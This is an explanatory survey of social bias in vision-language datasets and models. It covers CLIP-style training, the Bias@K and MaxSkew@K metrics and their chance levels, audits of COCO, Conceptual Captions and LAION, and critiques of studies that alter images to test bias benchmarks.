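# Debiasing vision-language datasets with synthetic contrast sets: methods and limits

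## Image-caption models, contrast sets and measures of bias

A synthetic contrast set is a group of machine-made images that show the same scene with different people in it, such as a kitchen with a man at the stove in one image and a woman in the other. Researchers make these sets because the photographs used to train vision-language models, which handle images and text together, show men and women in unequal numbers and in different surroundings, and the same is true of people of different races. Models trained on these photographs learn the pattern. Tests built from similar photographs contain it too, so it is hard to tell how much of a bad score comes from the model.

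The protected attributes considered here are gender, race, skin tone and age, which should make no difference to how a system treats a person. Few photographs come with self-reported identities, so studies use perceived gender or perceived race, the label that an annotator or a program assigns from appearance or caption. This label may differ from the person's identity. Much of the work also assumes just two genders. Smith, Farinha and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Balancing the Picture* that this simplification risks erasing non-binary people.

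### How the models learn from captions

The best-known model of this kind is CLIP, from OpenAI. It has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers), and a text encoder, which does the same for a sentence. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two together on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. At each training step the model receives N pairs and computes the similarity of every image with every caption, N × N scores in all. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. Training pushes the scores of the N true pairs up and the other N² − N scores down. For image i, with image vector vᵢ and caption vector tᵢ, the quantity to minimise is

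−log [ exp(γ vᵢ·tᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(γ vᵢ·tⱼ) ]

where the sum runs over all the captions in the batch and γ is a scale that the model also learns. A mirror-image term does the same for each caption against all the images, and the loss is the average of the two. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so every image had one right caption and 32,767 wrong ones.

Any feature that helps with this sorting lowers the loss, whether or not anyone wanted the model to use it. If captions about cooking mostly accompany photographs of women, for example, encoders that pick up on signs that the person is a woman will sort better. Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) show in *CLIP the Bias* that CLIP associates ties, cars and tools with men. They also point out that removing the direct link between men and pilots from the data can leave an indirect one, because a cockpit looks like machinery,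 and machinery may appear with men elsewhere in the data.

A CLIP-type model is any model with this pair of encoders and this kind of training. A search engine built on one can compute the vectors of its images in advance. When a user types a query, the engine encodes the text, ranks the images by cosine similarity and returns the top K. Mistral's encoder, described in *Clipstral* (2026), still uses the same loss, on a pool of about 7.6 billion image-text pairs with roughly 150,000 at each step, and search over large media collections is still a main use.

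A generative vision-language model takes an image and a prompt and writes an answer or a caption. *Towards Efficient Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the standard design. A vision encoder turns patches of the image into vectors, a small network called the projector converts these into the form the language model uses for words, and the language model then generates text piece by piece. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) train such models in two stages, first the projector alone and then the projector and language model together. The vision encoder often comes from CLIP-type training, so any associations it has learned with men or women can carry over into the written answers, in addition to any from the language model.

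A tester can check a CLIP-type model for bias by counting who appears near the top of its rankings. Because a generative model produces prose, the tester has to compare what it writes about one person with what it writes about another. The scores defined below all apply to rankings.

### Two kinds of imbalance

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues divide dataset bias into representation bias and association bias. Representation bias is the largest gap between a group's share of the data and a chosen target share. If the target is half men and half women, a collection with men in 80% of the images and women in the rest has a representation bias of 0.3. Association bias measures how much the frequency of labelled content, such as an occupation, differs between images with and without a given group. It is the largest such difference across all groups and labelled contents.

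Hirota, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough*, write this second part as an inequality. For content a and group g, the data contain a spurious correlation if

p(a|g) ≠ p(a)

that is, if the chance of finding the content in an image of that group differs from the chance of finding it in an image of anyone. An invented collection shows how the two parts come apart. Take 1,000 photographs of men and 1,000 of women, with a skateboard in 100 of the men's and 20 of the women's. The head counts are perfect. But p(skateboard|man) is 0.10 and p(skateboard|woman) is 0.02, against 0.06 overall, so the association bias for skateboards is 0.08.

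A "spurious" correlation is normally one with no causal basis, and *SocialCounterfactuals* (Howard, Madasu and colleagues, 2024) uses the word in that sense when it describes social bias as one troubling sort of spurious correlation. The inequality, however, holds for any dependence, including ones that nobody would want to remove. *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away* (Berg, Hall and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a search for 19th-century dockworkers, where the user should expect a surplus of men. Because the inequality doesn't distinguish between these cases, somebody has to decide which associations count as faults before the balancing starts.

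The oldest remedy is resampling, which balances a dataset by dropping or repeating existing images. In the invented collection, dropping 80 of the skateboarding men balances the number of skateboarders but leaves 920 men and 1,000 women, so 80 women without skateboards must also be dropped. Repeating the 20 skateboarding women five times each instead adds no new women or skateboards. Both methods balance only labelled contents. Hirota and colleagues note that the correlation can survive in combinations of objects and in unlabelled properties such as colour.

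### Contrast sets, in language and in images

Each member of a contrast set is a counterfactual image, showing a scene as it would look with a different person in it. If every scene in a collection occurs once with a man and once with a woman, then p(a|g) = p(a) for every attribute a of the scene, labelled or not. Contrast sets are attractive because nobody has to list the objects, colours or combinations to be balanced. However, the balance holds only if the two images of each scene differ in the person's apparent gender and in nothing else.

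The term "contrast set" comes from research on language. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) worried that models do well on tests by exploiting gaps in the test data. For instance, in one collection of sentence pairs used to test whether models can tell if the first sentence implies the second, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never occur in pairs where it does. A model can use that pattern to score better without understanding implication. The researchers therefore had experts edit test items from ten datasets by hand, making small changes that normally alter the correct answer. One item pairs a photograph with the true statement that two similarly coloured chow dogs are face to face. Changing "two" to "three", or the dogs to cats, makes the statement false.

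They define a contrast set around an item x as any sample of inputs x′ within a small distance of x, usually chosen so that the right answer differs. A model is consistent on the set only if it gets every member right. Models performed up to 25% worse on the edited items than on the original tests. Creating roughly 1,000 edited items took about a week of one person's work.

Image sets for studying bias borrow the small edit and reverse its purpose. When Gardner and colleagues change a word, the right answer should flip, and a model fails by not noticing. When someone replaces the man at the stove with a woman, the right answer to "a person cooking" should stay exactly as it was, and a model fails by reacting. So the image sets test for indifference, whereas the language sets mostly tested for attention. (If the caption does mention gender, as in "a woman cooking", the older logic returns: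 the model ought to tell the two images apart.)

Gardner and colleagues note that contrast sets for language tasks have only negative predictive power. Failing one reveals a problem, but passing doesn't rule problems out, because no set covers every nearby case. The same limit applies to image-caption models. A model that treats a male and a female cook alike may still treat a man and a woman at a lathe differently.

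Hand editing was practical for sentences but is much less so for photographs. Le, Lal and Howard (2023) argue in *COCO-Counterfactuals* that the work needs skill with both text and images, and that natural photographs vary too much for anyone to expect to find ready-made pairs. The situation changed with diffusion, a method of image generation in which a model starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by a text prompt. A diffusion model can draw the same scene twice from two prompts, but a small change in the wording tends to alter the whole picture. In Le and colleagues' example, replacing a remote in a child's hand with a toy may also change the face, the clothes and the background. Sharing some of the model's internal attention patterns between the two runs keeps more of the picture fixed. Inpainting is stricter because the model fills in only a masked region, here the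 person, and leaves the rest of the photograph unchanged. In instruction-based editing, the user supplies an image and a command such as "turn this person into a woman", and the model returns an altered version.

Other researchers change the model instead of the data. Wang, Liu and Wang (2021), in *Are Gender-Neutral Queries Really Gender-Neutral?*, removed the 100 dimensions of CLIP's vectors that carry the most information about gender. On one test, their measure of gender imbalance in search results fell by 22%, while the share of searches with the right image in the top ten fell from 88% to 86%. Berg and colleagues put two learned vectors in front of each query and trained them against a second network that predicts a person's gender from the similarity scores, so that the scores reveal less about gender. Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via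 Biased Prompts*, corrected the model with a mathematical projection that needs no extra training or data. Methods like these can require few resources, and they suit people who have no access to the original training set. But evaluating them still requires a sound test. If the test photographs are unbalanced, it is unclear what a lower score means, so contrast sets are useful even to someone who plans to fix the model directly.

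### Three scores for image search

Most tests of CLIP-type models begin with a neutral query, a search text that mentions no protected attribute. Wang and colleagues create these queries by replacing gendered words in existing captions, so "a man in a red helmet" becomes "a person in a red helmet". They also take the gender labels from captions. An image counts as male if its captions contain masculine words and no feminine ones, as female in the reverse case, and otherwise as neither.

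Their score is Bias@K. For a query q, let M be the number of male images among the top K results and W the number of female ones. Then

δ(q) = (M − W) / (M + W), or 0 if M + W = 0

Bias@K = the average of δ(q) over all queries

The score runs from −1 (only women) to 1 (only men).

The other two come from recruitment. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, wanted to know whether LinkedIn's search for job candidates favoured some groups, and defined, for each group g,

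Skew@K(g) = ln( share of g in the top K / desired share of g )

MaxSkew@K = the largest Skew@K(g) over all groups

A group's skew is zero when it has exactly its desired share, positive when it has more, and negative when it has less. MaxSkew@K therefore measures how over-represented the most over-represented group is, but not which group that is. Berg and colleagues brought both scores to vision-language models.

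Wang and colleagues searched a photograph collection with CLIP for "a person is cooking", and only two of the top ten images showed women. If the other eight all showed men, δ(q) is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. With a desired share of one half for each gender, the skew for men is ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 and the skew for women is ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.92, so MaxSkew@10 is 0.47. However, this is only one query, and ten tosses of a fair coin would split at least this unevenly about 11% of the time.

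MaxSkew depends heavily on the desired share, which Geyik and colleagues allow to come from a baseline population, a legal mandate or a voluntary commitment. In their worked example, the qualified candidates are 40% men and the top 100 results contain 20 men and 80 women. The skew for men is ln(0.2/0.4) = −0.69 (the paper prints −0.3, which is the base-10 logarithm), and the skew for women, hence MaxSkew@100, is ln(0.8/0.6) = 0.29. With a target of one half, MaxSkew@100 would have been 0.47. In the earlier example of the cooks, if the search results stay the same but the target becomes the make-up of a pool in which 70% of the gendered images show men, MaxSkew@10 drops from 0.47 to 0.13.

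Smith and colleagues take the second approach and set the desired share to the group's share of the whole dataset. They also say that a score of zero means the results contain equal numbers of men and women. With that desired share, this is true only if the dataset itself is balanced. If it isn't, a score of zero means that the results have the same proportions of men and women as the dataset.

Bias@K can be positive or negative, so opposite errors cancel when it is averaged over queries. A model that returned only men for half of the queries and only women for the other half would score zero, the best possible value. MaxSkew@K with equal targets would give that model ln 2, or 0.69, the worst possible value for two groups. Because MaxSkew@K is never negative, averaging doesn't cancel these errors, but it also doesn't cancel imbalances that arise by chance.

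### What a random ranking scores

The chance level of a bias measure is the score a model gets by ranking images at random. This score is usually not zero, even though such a model does not associate cooking with either men or women.

Take Bias@K first. Smith and colleagues tested on the validation photographs of COCO, a standard captioned collection, in which they labelled 1,275 images male, 539 female and 3,186 neither. A random draw of gendered images from this pool has an expected δ of

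(1,275 − 539) / (1,275 + 539) = 736 / 1,814 ≈ 0.41

When K is small, some draws contain no gendered image and score 0, which slightly lowers the expected Bias@K. This happens in about one in ten draws of five images, so the expected Bias@5 is 0.36. Such draws are rare at K = 10, where the expected value is 0.40. Smith and colleagues ran a random model and got 0.37 at K = 5 and 0.40 at K = 10.

MaxSkew@K is above zero on average for a random ranking, even when the pool is perfectly balanced. A random draw of 25 images from a pool that is half men and half women cannot split evenly, and the larger group averages about 14.5 images. The score is the logarithm of the larger group's count divided by 12.5, which averages about 0.145. With 100 images, the larger group averages about 54 and the score about 0.075. The random model of Smith and colleagues scored 0.14 and 0.07 on their balanced version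 of COCO. Drawing without replacement would roughly account for the small remaining gap if the balanced pool held 539 images of each gender.

| Score | Pool | Calculated chance level | Reported for a random model | Reported for CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias@5 | 1,275 male, 539 female | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Bias@10 | 1,275 male, 539 female | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| MaxSkew@25 | half male, half female | 0.145 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
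| MaxSkew@100 | half male, half female | 0.075 | 0.07 | 0.19 |

A random model's average MaxSkew@K stays above zero however many queries are run, because the measure counts a chance excess of either men or women as skew. With Bias@K, on a pool with equal numbers of men and women, an excess of men on one query offsets an excess of women on another, so the random model averages 0.00.

So a non-zero score is not in itself evidence of bias. Wang and colleagues found that CLIP had a Bias@10 of 0.26 on one set of COCO photographs and 0.21 on a larger one, and called the bias severe. If those photographs had roughly the make-up that Smith and colleagues counted, a random ranking would have scored around 0.40. CLIP's results contained more men than women, but so did the pool, and Bias@K cannot separate the model's bias from the pool's imbalance.

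A good part of the gap between CLIP's 0.23 and the random model's 0.40 probably has nothing to do with gender, so the gap doesn't show that CLIP is fairer than chance either. Many COCO captions describe no person. When the query is a bowl of fruit, a competent model returns bowls of fruit and no gendered images, so the query adds a 0 to the average. A random model returns some images of men and women whatever the query is.

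The MaxSkew comparison is cleaner because here CLIP scores above chance on a balanced pool. Its 0.24 at K = 25 corresponds to about 16 images of the larger group out of 25, where luck alone gives 14.5. At K = 100, the larger group has about 60 images, against 54 by luck. The raw score is higher at the top of the ranking (0.24 against 0.19), but most of that difference also appears in the chance levels. Subtracting the chance level is too crude a correction, because luck adds less to the score when there is already a real tilt, but treating the whole 0.24 as bias is a larger error.

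Chance matters much less when K is large. Berg and colleagues measured MaxSkew@1000 for gender on a set of face images and found values between 0.19 and 0.29 across nine models. For an evenly split set, the chance level at K = 1,000 is only about 0.02, so chance explains almost none of that skew. The chance level rises with the number of groups, and it is far higher in tests like those of Howard and colleagues, who retrieve 12 images at a time and sort them into 12 combinations of race and gender.

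## What real datasets and tests on real photographs show

Many tests of gender bias use photographs from COCO. Smith and colleagues labelled its 118,287 training images by gender, reading together the five captions that different writers had given each image. They labelled 30,541 images (25.8%) male and 11,781 (9.9%) female, a ratio of 2.6 to 1, and left the remaining 75,965 (64.2%) undefined. An undefined image may show no people, a man and a woman side by side, or one person whom every writer called "a skier". Misspelled words in the captions also leave some images undefined. Because unclear images were left undefined, the male and female labels are fairly reliable.

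To see where men and women appear, Smith and colleagues removed the gendered words from the captions, turned each image's captions into a vector with a language model, and sorted the images into 20 clusters of similar content. The male share is 27.9 percentage points above the collection's average in the skateboarding cluster, 24.0 points above it in baseball and other ball games, and 19.7 points above it in formal wear. It is 16.2 points below average in kitchens, 14.0 below in bathrooms and 30.7 below in street scenes with umbrellas and fire hydrants. Most sports have an above-average male share, but tennis is 6.0 points below average.

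These figures are easy to misread because the average is heavily male. The counts suggest that men make up about 70% of the labelled images. If so, the kitchen cluster is still slightly more than half male, the skateboarding cluster is almost all male, and the street scenes are the only one of the 20 clusters with more women than men.

Smith and colleagues then trained classifiers to guess gender without seeing the person. They scored them by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random male image above a random female one, which is 50% for pure guessing. With every person blacked out, an image classifier reached 63.4%. The same kind of classifier reached only 71.9% on the untouched photographs, so the scenery alone supplied more than half of its advantage over guessing. However, 71.9% is a poor result. CLIP names the gender correctly in 93.6% of COCO's person images with no training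 for the task, and a stronger classifier might well find more clues in the background too. (The black boxes also keep the outline dimensions of the person, which could give away a little.)

A classifier that read captions with the gendered words neutralised did better, at 78.0%. Some of that probably comes from words missed by the replacement list, which has 14 pairs and doesn't include "guy" or "dress".

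*Men Also Like Shopping* (2017) studied models whose predictions are more skewed by gender than their training data. *Women Also Snowboard* (2018) found gender imbalance in COCO's captions and proposed a correction for captioning models. Both papers studied hand-annotated datasets, whereas newer vision-language models learn from web pages, where nobody has checked the captions.

### Collections scraped from the web

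In *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets*, Garcia, Hirota and colleagues examined Conceptual Captions, a collection of 3.3 million web images and their accompanying descriptive text. They paid crowd workers to label 35,347 people in 18,889 of the images, with three workers for each person. The workers judged age, gender, skin tone and ethnicity from a crop of the person, so that the surroundings wouldn't influence their answers, and judged activity and emotion from the whole image.

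Men made up 63.6% of the people and women 35.1%. White men appeared 13,651 times and Black women 823 times. The workers marked 26.9% of the men and 5.1% of the women as doing sport, and 21% of the men and 42.8% of the women as posing. About half of the women looked happy and about half of the men looked neutral. The workers agreed almost perfectly on gender but much less on ethnicity. Most of them lived in the United States.

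COCO and the scraped collection, Conceptual Captions, are both badly skewed by gender and skin tone, but there is no clear evidence here that scraping made the skew worse. Garcia and colleagues conclude that Conceptual Captions is more unbalanced, based on gaps in percentage points. The gap between men and women is 28.5 points in Conceptual Captions and 23.7 in COCO, where an earlier team of annotators labelled 47.4% of people as men and 23.7% as women. But many people in COCO got neither label, which shrinks the gap. Measured as a ratio, the imbalance is larger in COCO, with 2.0 men per woman against 1.8 in Conceptual Captions. The skin-tone comparison also reverses when measured as a ratio, with 7.5 lighter-skinned people for each darker-skinned one in COCO and 5.1 in Conceptual Captions.

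Garcia and colleagues used the same annotations to test two captioning models. They masked the gendered words in the models' captions and trained a classifier to guess the gender of the person described. It was right 74.7% of the time for one model and 76.7% for the other. These figures were only 2.0 and 2.7 points higher than for captions written by people, so most of what the classifier picked up was already in the human captions. The results varied by 3.7 and 1.8 points between training runs.

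*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger audit, of a public collection of about 400 million image-text pairs from the web that was used to train several open CLIP-type models. The collection was too large to label by hand, so the researchers had three generative vision-language models label a sample, kept mainly the cases where all three agreed, and trained classifiers on these to label the rest. They labelled nearly 200 million people in 107.5 million images this way. On 648 images that two people checked, the gender classifier never confused men with women, although it sometimes assigned a gender where the checkers saw no clear sign of one. For race and ethnicity, agreement between the classifier and people was only moderate, about the same as agreement between people.

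About 42% of the people were men and 35% were women, with the rest unclear or mixed. More than half had no clear race label. Among the rest, White people were the largest group, about four times as numerous as Black people, the second largest.

Girrbach and colleagues also searched the original captions for 63 words related to crime. In images whose captions contained these words, the share of men was 57% higher than in the collection as a whole, the share of people perceived as Black was 51% higher, and the share perceived as Middle Eastern was 206% higher, or about three times its usual level. The people in these images are not always described as criminals, since the captions also cover victims, police officers and actors. But a CLIP-type model learns only which words go with which pictures, so it may pick up the association regardless of the person's role.

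### From the data to the models, by occupation and social role

Head counts can't explain why a model connects men with one job and women with another. For that, Girrbach and colleagues took thousands of words for occupations, social roles and traits, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner", and kept the 2,617 entries that occurred at least 100 times in LAION-400M. For each word they computed the proportion of women among the single-gender images whose captions contain it. Then they measured the leaning of a CLIP-type model trained on the same data. For a word c, with F a set of images of women and M a set of images of men, the measure is

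d(c) = [ mean similarity of c to F − mean similarity of c to M ] / standard deviation of the similarities

A positive d(c) means the model places the word closer to women. For role and occupation words, a straight line fitted to the two quantities gave an R² between 0.57 and 0.71, depending on which set of face or body images represented men and women. Images from LAION itself gave the highest value. The researchers also generated up to 500 pictures per word with two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, which was trained on related data, and counted the women. The R² values were 0.63 and 0.64.

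They summarise this as data co-occurrence predicting 60–70% of the models' gender bias. That overstates the result, because R² is only the share of the variation between words that the line accounts for. If a model doubled every imbalance in its data, the fit would be perfect but the bias would be twice as large. The result is good evidence that the words that lean female in the model are mostly the same ones that lean female in the data, but it does not show how much bias the model adds or removes overall. Curved fits raised R² by only one to three points. Girrbach and colleagues suspect that much of the remaining variation arises indirectly, through ungendered words that often occur near gendered ones. Their attempt to repeat the analysis for race was inconclusive, because too few of the words occurred often enough with people who were not White.

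Stereotypes are also most lopsided for occupations. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) reports tests in which several generations of image generators drew 100 pictures for each occupation. Programmers were 97–100% male with every model, firefighters 94–100% and scientists 82–99%. The generators under-represented women by wide margins compared with US workforce statistics, but such comparisons depend on the statistic chosen. The benchmark for "cleaner" was 46% female, a blend of janitors (about 29% female) and maids and housekeepers (about 89%), so whether a model that draws mostly one of these groups looks biased would depend on which group it draws.

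Generative vision-language models also infer gender from work clothes and settings. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) made four kinds of model guess the gender of figures with hidden faces in 15 occupations. One model guessed male and cited a high-visibility jacket. For some occupations, signals in the networks' middle layers leaned female while most answers were male, and the reverse never happened. Most of the pictures were synthetic, but the effect reappeared with real photographs of construction workers and nurses whose gender was not visible. Hiding gender makes this cleaner evidence than most, but it also means the test can't show whether models would treat a visibly female builder differently from a visibly male one.

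### Does the source of the data matter more than its size?

OpenAI has never released the 400 million image-text pairs used to train CLIP, so outsiders cannot count the people in them. OpenCLIP, an open project that uses the same training method, trained its models on versions of LAION with 400 million and 2 billion pairs. *Data Matters Most* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025) uses the two model families to compare data sources. It tests a smaller and a larger image encoder (B/32 and L/14) on FairFace, a set of cropped portraits balanced by race and gender, and on PATA, which has 4,934 photographs of people in scenes such as offices and laboratories.

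Three probes tested whether a model matched people with words for crime, coldness versus warmth, and weakness versus competence. The skew score here is a relative gap, calculated without a logarithm. If a model attaches a crime word to 12% of one group and 8% of another, the skew is 0.5. The table shows averages across the three probes, calculated from the published scores, and a higher score means the model's matches are more uneven between groups.

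| Model | Training pairs | Gender, FairFace | Gender, PATA | Race, FairFace | Race, PATA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, smaller | 400M, OpenAI | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.87 | 1.31 |
| CLIP, larger | 400M, OpenAI | 0.19 | 0.14 | 1.90 | 0.68 |
| OpenCLIP, smaller | 400M, LAION | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| OpenCLIP, larger | 400M, LAION | 1.12 | 1.14 | 1.10 | 0.87 |
| OpenCLIP, smaller | 2B, LAION | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
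| OpenCLIP, larger | 2B, LAION | 1.21 | 0.57 | 1.53 | 1.66 |

With the larger encoder and 400 million pairs, OpenCLIP's gender skew is far higher than CLIP's on both sets of images. With the smaller encoder, it is higher on one set and lower on the other. Al Sahili and colleagues state in their abstract that switching to LAION improves gender fairness and worsens racial skew, but in their scores, gender skew rises in three of four comparisons and racial skew falls in three of four.

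They also conclude that growing LAION from 400 million to 2 billion pairs makes OpenCLIP more biased. Gender bias scores rise on FairFace but fall on PATA, and race bias scores rise in three of four cases. These results are too mixed to support a general rule that more data increases or reduces bias.

The crime probe accounts for most of these averages, but a handful of images can change its relative gap a lot. The larger OpenCLIP models attached crime words to only 3% of the FairFace portraits, which is a few hundred images spread over seven racial groups. Skew also doesn't measure how often a model attaches negative words overall, so a model that attaches insulting words to every group equally gets a skew of zero. CLIP attached words for coldness to 55–62% of the portraits, and OpenCLIP trained on 400 million pairs attached them to 16–20%.

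In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) compared 131 CLIP-type models trained on 26 datasets. They measured how much closer each model places one group than another to pleasant words and images, and used a regression to separate the effects of the dataset, its size, the architecture and the number of parameters. Only the choice of dataset had a statistically significant effect. Dataset size had no significant effect, which contradicts Berg and colleagues' earlier finding, from nine models, that larger datasets went with less bias.

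The reference dataset in this regression was CC12M, whose makers replaced people's names with a general word for "person". Compared with CC12M, OpenAI's data raised the bias score by 0.35 and LAION raised it by 0.33. The highest coefficient, 0.61, was for a dataset that a neural network had filtered for quality. Ghate and colleagues take this as a warning that such filtering amplifies social bias.

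One reason to doubt that reading is that some of the 26 tests don't measure social bias. They test, for example, whether a model associates flowers more strongly than insects with pleasantness, or musical instruments more strongly than weapons. Models that perform better on ordinary tasks score higher on these tests (correlations of 0.44 to 0.82), presumably because they represent the pictures and words more accurately. The regression pools these tests with the ones on race, gender and age, so a dataset that produces better models can look like one that produces more biased models. This objection doesn't affect the finding that datasets matter, but it may undermine the ranking of datasets from fair to unfair.

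Models from different sources score almost the same on everyday photographs. Smith and colleagues tested CLIP and both sizes of OpenCLIP on 3,973 COCO photographs of single people and got MaxSkew@25 scores of 0.27, 0.26 and 0.27. The models may really differ on words like "criminal" but not on descriptions of people eating pizza. Alternatively, the COCO score may mostly reflect the photographs, which were the same for all three models.

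### A word counter that scores like CLIP

Smith and colleagues tested this possibility with a ranker that has no neural network and no training from which it could learn a stereotype. It uses TF-IDF, a formula that gives a word more weight the more often it occurs in a text and the fewer other texts contain it. Given a gender-neutral query, the ranker finds COCO captions that share the query's distinctive words, without using the images. Gendered words are removed from the captions too.

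| Ranker | MaxSkew@25, COCO as it is | MaxSkew@100, COCO as it is | MaxSkew@25, equal numbers | MaxSkew@100, equal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Word counter | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| CLIP | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

The word counter and CLIP are within 0.01 of each other in every column. A query about a person on a skateboard retrieves captions about skateboards, and the images with those captions show men, which raises the score. Any ranker that finds skateboards will raise it in the same way. Equalising the numbers of men and women in the pool helps only slightly, because the skateboarders in it are still men.

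A random ranking is the wrong baseline for CLIP on these photographs because it ignores the query as well as gender. A fairer baseline is a ranker that ignores gender but is good at finding what the user asked for. CLIP's measured gender bias is no higher than that ranker's.

A MaxSkew@25 of 0.28 on COCO is no evidence that CLIP reacts to gender, because the word counter gets 0.29 with almost no information about gender beyond words such as "guy" and "dress" that remain in the captions. CLIP may still react to gender, since two rankers can reach the same average for different reasons. It might follow the scene a little less closely than the word counter does and the person's gender a little more.

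### Altering the photographs

If the surroundings drive the score, changing them should change it. Hirota, who also led the 2024 study of resampling, Hachiuma and colleagues tested this in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025). They used four sets of real photographs with gender labels: COCO-gender, FACET, MIAP and PHASE (the annotations by Garcia and colleagues). After they removed images with several people, each set had between 4,724 and 28,785 photographs, with 1.7 to 3.1 men per woman.

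Their causal argument starts from three quantities: the gender g of the person in the image, the other features b of the image, and the model's output o. A bias test is supposed to measure the direct influence of g on o. But g is also linked to b, and b influences o as well. The chance of an output for a given gender is

p(o|g) = ∫ p(o|g, b) p(b|g) db

If the features are unrelated to gender, then p(b|g) = p(b), and men and women appear in the same mix of surroundings. Any difference in the model's output then comes from gender, and changing the surroundings while keeping their overall mix should leave the result about the same. If the features are related to gender, men and women appear in different surroundings. The difference in output then includes the model's response to those surroundings, so changing them will change the score.

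Hirota and colleagues confirmed the link between g and b by training classifiers to predict gender from one kind of information at a time. The training data had equal numbers of men and women. Classifiers given a list of the objects in the image were correct 71–81% of the time. Accuracy was 58–66% from the background with the person blacked out, and 56–68% from the image shrunk to 8 × 8 coloured squares. With lighting alone, accuracy was near chance on three of the datasets and 60% on PHASE.

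The figure for objects may partly reflect clothing as well as surroundings, because the detector also lists clothes, such as the skirt in the study's example. A classifier that guesses "woman" from a skirt is using how the person presents herself, not her surroundings. The coloured squares also include the person's clothes.

The researchers then altered the images in four ways, each at three strengths. They covered 10%, 20% or 30% of the detected objects, blurred the background, shifted the colours, or changed the brightness. They avoided image generators, which might have added their own biases. People who looked at 200 strongly altered images from each set still gave the original gender label at least 99.5% of the time.

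Hirota and colleagues measured bias in CLIP-type models with MaxSkew@1000, using equal numbers of men and women and prompts such as "a photo of a nurse" or "a photo of an unkind person". They report the size of each change in the score as a percentage, Δ, but not its direction. Covering 10% of the objects changed the score by up to 22%, and the slightest blur changed it by up to 43%. Brightness had little effect except on PHASE, where strong changes in brightness moved one CLIP model's score by 13%, compared with about 1% on the other three sets. PHASE is also the only set where lighting had predicted gender, which fits the causal argument well.

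The raw scores in the appendix of *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* also show the direction of the changes. Across 60 combinations of five models, four sets and three strengths, covering objects lowered the skew in 59, by at most about a quarter, and blurring the background raised it in 59. The decrease is what one would expect if objects carry part of the measured bias, although covering them may also just make the rankings more random. The increase is harder to reconcile with the idea that backgrounds inflate the score, since blurring them should then have lowered it. Perhaps the models rely more on the person when the scene is blurred, which would mean that the clear backgrounds had been masking a reaction to gender, or perhaps they respond strangely to blurred pictures.

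This exposes a weak step in the causal argument, which requires the alteration to keep the overall mix of features the same. Neither heavy blur nor black rectangles does that, since few of the original photographs looked like this. A score can therefore change under blurring even if the backgrounds had nothing to do with gender, for instance because the model's reaction to men and women differs between sharp and blurred images. A large Δ shows that the score depends on the state of the surroundings, but not how much of the original score was due to them.

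For generative models, the percentage changes are much larger but much less meaningful. Six models answered 81 questions about each person's character, skills and suitable jobs with "yes", "no" or "unsure". The score was the share of "yes" answers for men minus the share for women. Under the lightest background blur, LLaVA-OneVision's score on COCO-gender changed by 166%, as the gap in favour of women grew from 1.1 to 3.0 percentage points. Almost all the original gaps were below 4 points, and many were below 1, so even slight shifts become large percentages. Hirota and colleagues left out the cases closest to zero for this reason. The small totals may also hide larger effects, because if the answers are pooled with their signs, opposite leanings on different jobs cancel out, as they do in Bias@K.

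The same goes for the reordering of models, which Hirota and colleagues present as a reason not to trust these tests to pick the less biased model. On FACET, Qwen2-VL went from least biased on the original photographs to second most biased once objects were covered. But its original gap was 0.65 points and the next two models had gaps of 0.68 and 0.72, so the three were nearly tied. Among the CLIP-type models on COCO-gender, blurring reordered the middle of the ranking and, at two strengths, changed which model was least biased, while SigLIP stayed the most skewed throughout. The conclusion therefore holds for models with similar scores, but large differences seem to be more stable.

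### Can any test be free of such features?

Hirota and colleagues argue that better photographs won't solve the problem. Most features that correlate with gender, such as colour or the look of a background, are unlabelled, and some are nearly impossible to label, so no one can balance them. Removing everything that correlates with gender risks discarding information the model legitimately needs. Synthetic images also introduce patterns from the generator that made them.

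Their argument is about what happens in practice, and it does not establish the "impossibility" they put in a heading. They concede that synthetic portraits that vary one facial trait at a time eliminate many of the correlations that come from backgrounds. The objection to generators is serious, but its strength depends on how much a given generator changes besides the person, which researchers can measure.

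Their own proposal is to publish two numbers for each model, the bias score and its average Δ. In their example, a model with a gap of 0.05 and a Δ of 10% counts as more reliably unbiased than one with a gap of 0.03 and a Δ of 50%. They also suggest a combined score,

β = bias × (1 + αΔ)

where α sets how heavily instability counts. With α = 1 and Δ written as a fraction, the first model gets 0.055 and the second 0.045, so the formula prefers the model that the example marks down. It agrees with the example only when α is above 2.

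Because Δ is the change divided by the original score, multiplying it by the bias cancels the division. For a single alteration, β is therefore the bias plus α times the absolute change. The absolute change seems better to publish than Δ because it doesn't become very large when a model is close to unbiased. If published with its sign, it would also show whether the surroundings had been adding to the measured bias or masking it.

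### What photographs alone leave open

Comparing men and women in the same setting, such as on skateboards or in kitchens, corrects the problem when the dataset has enough images of both. COCO's skateboarding cluster has hardly any women, and statistical adjustment cannot make up for the missing images. Where there are a few women, they may differ from the men in ways nobody recorded. For example, a larger share of them may be posing rather than riding.

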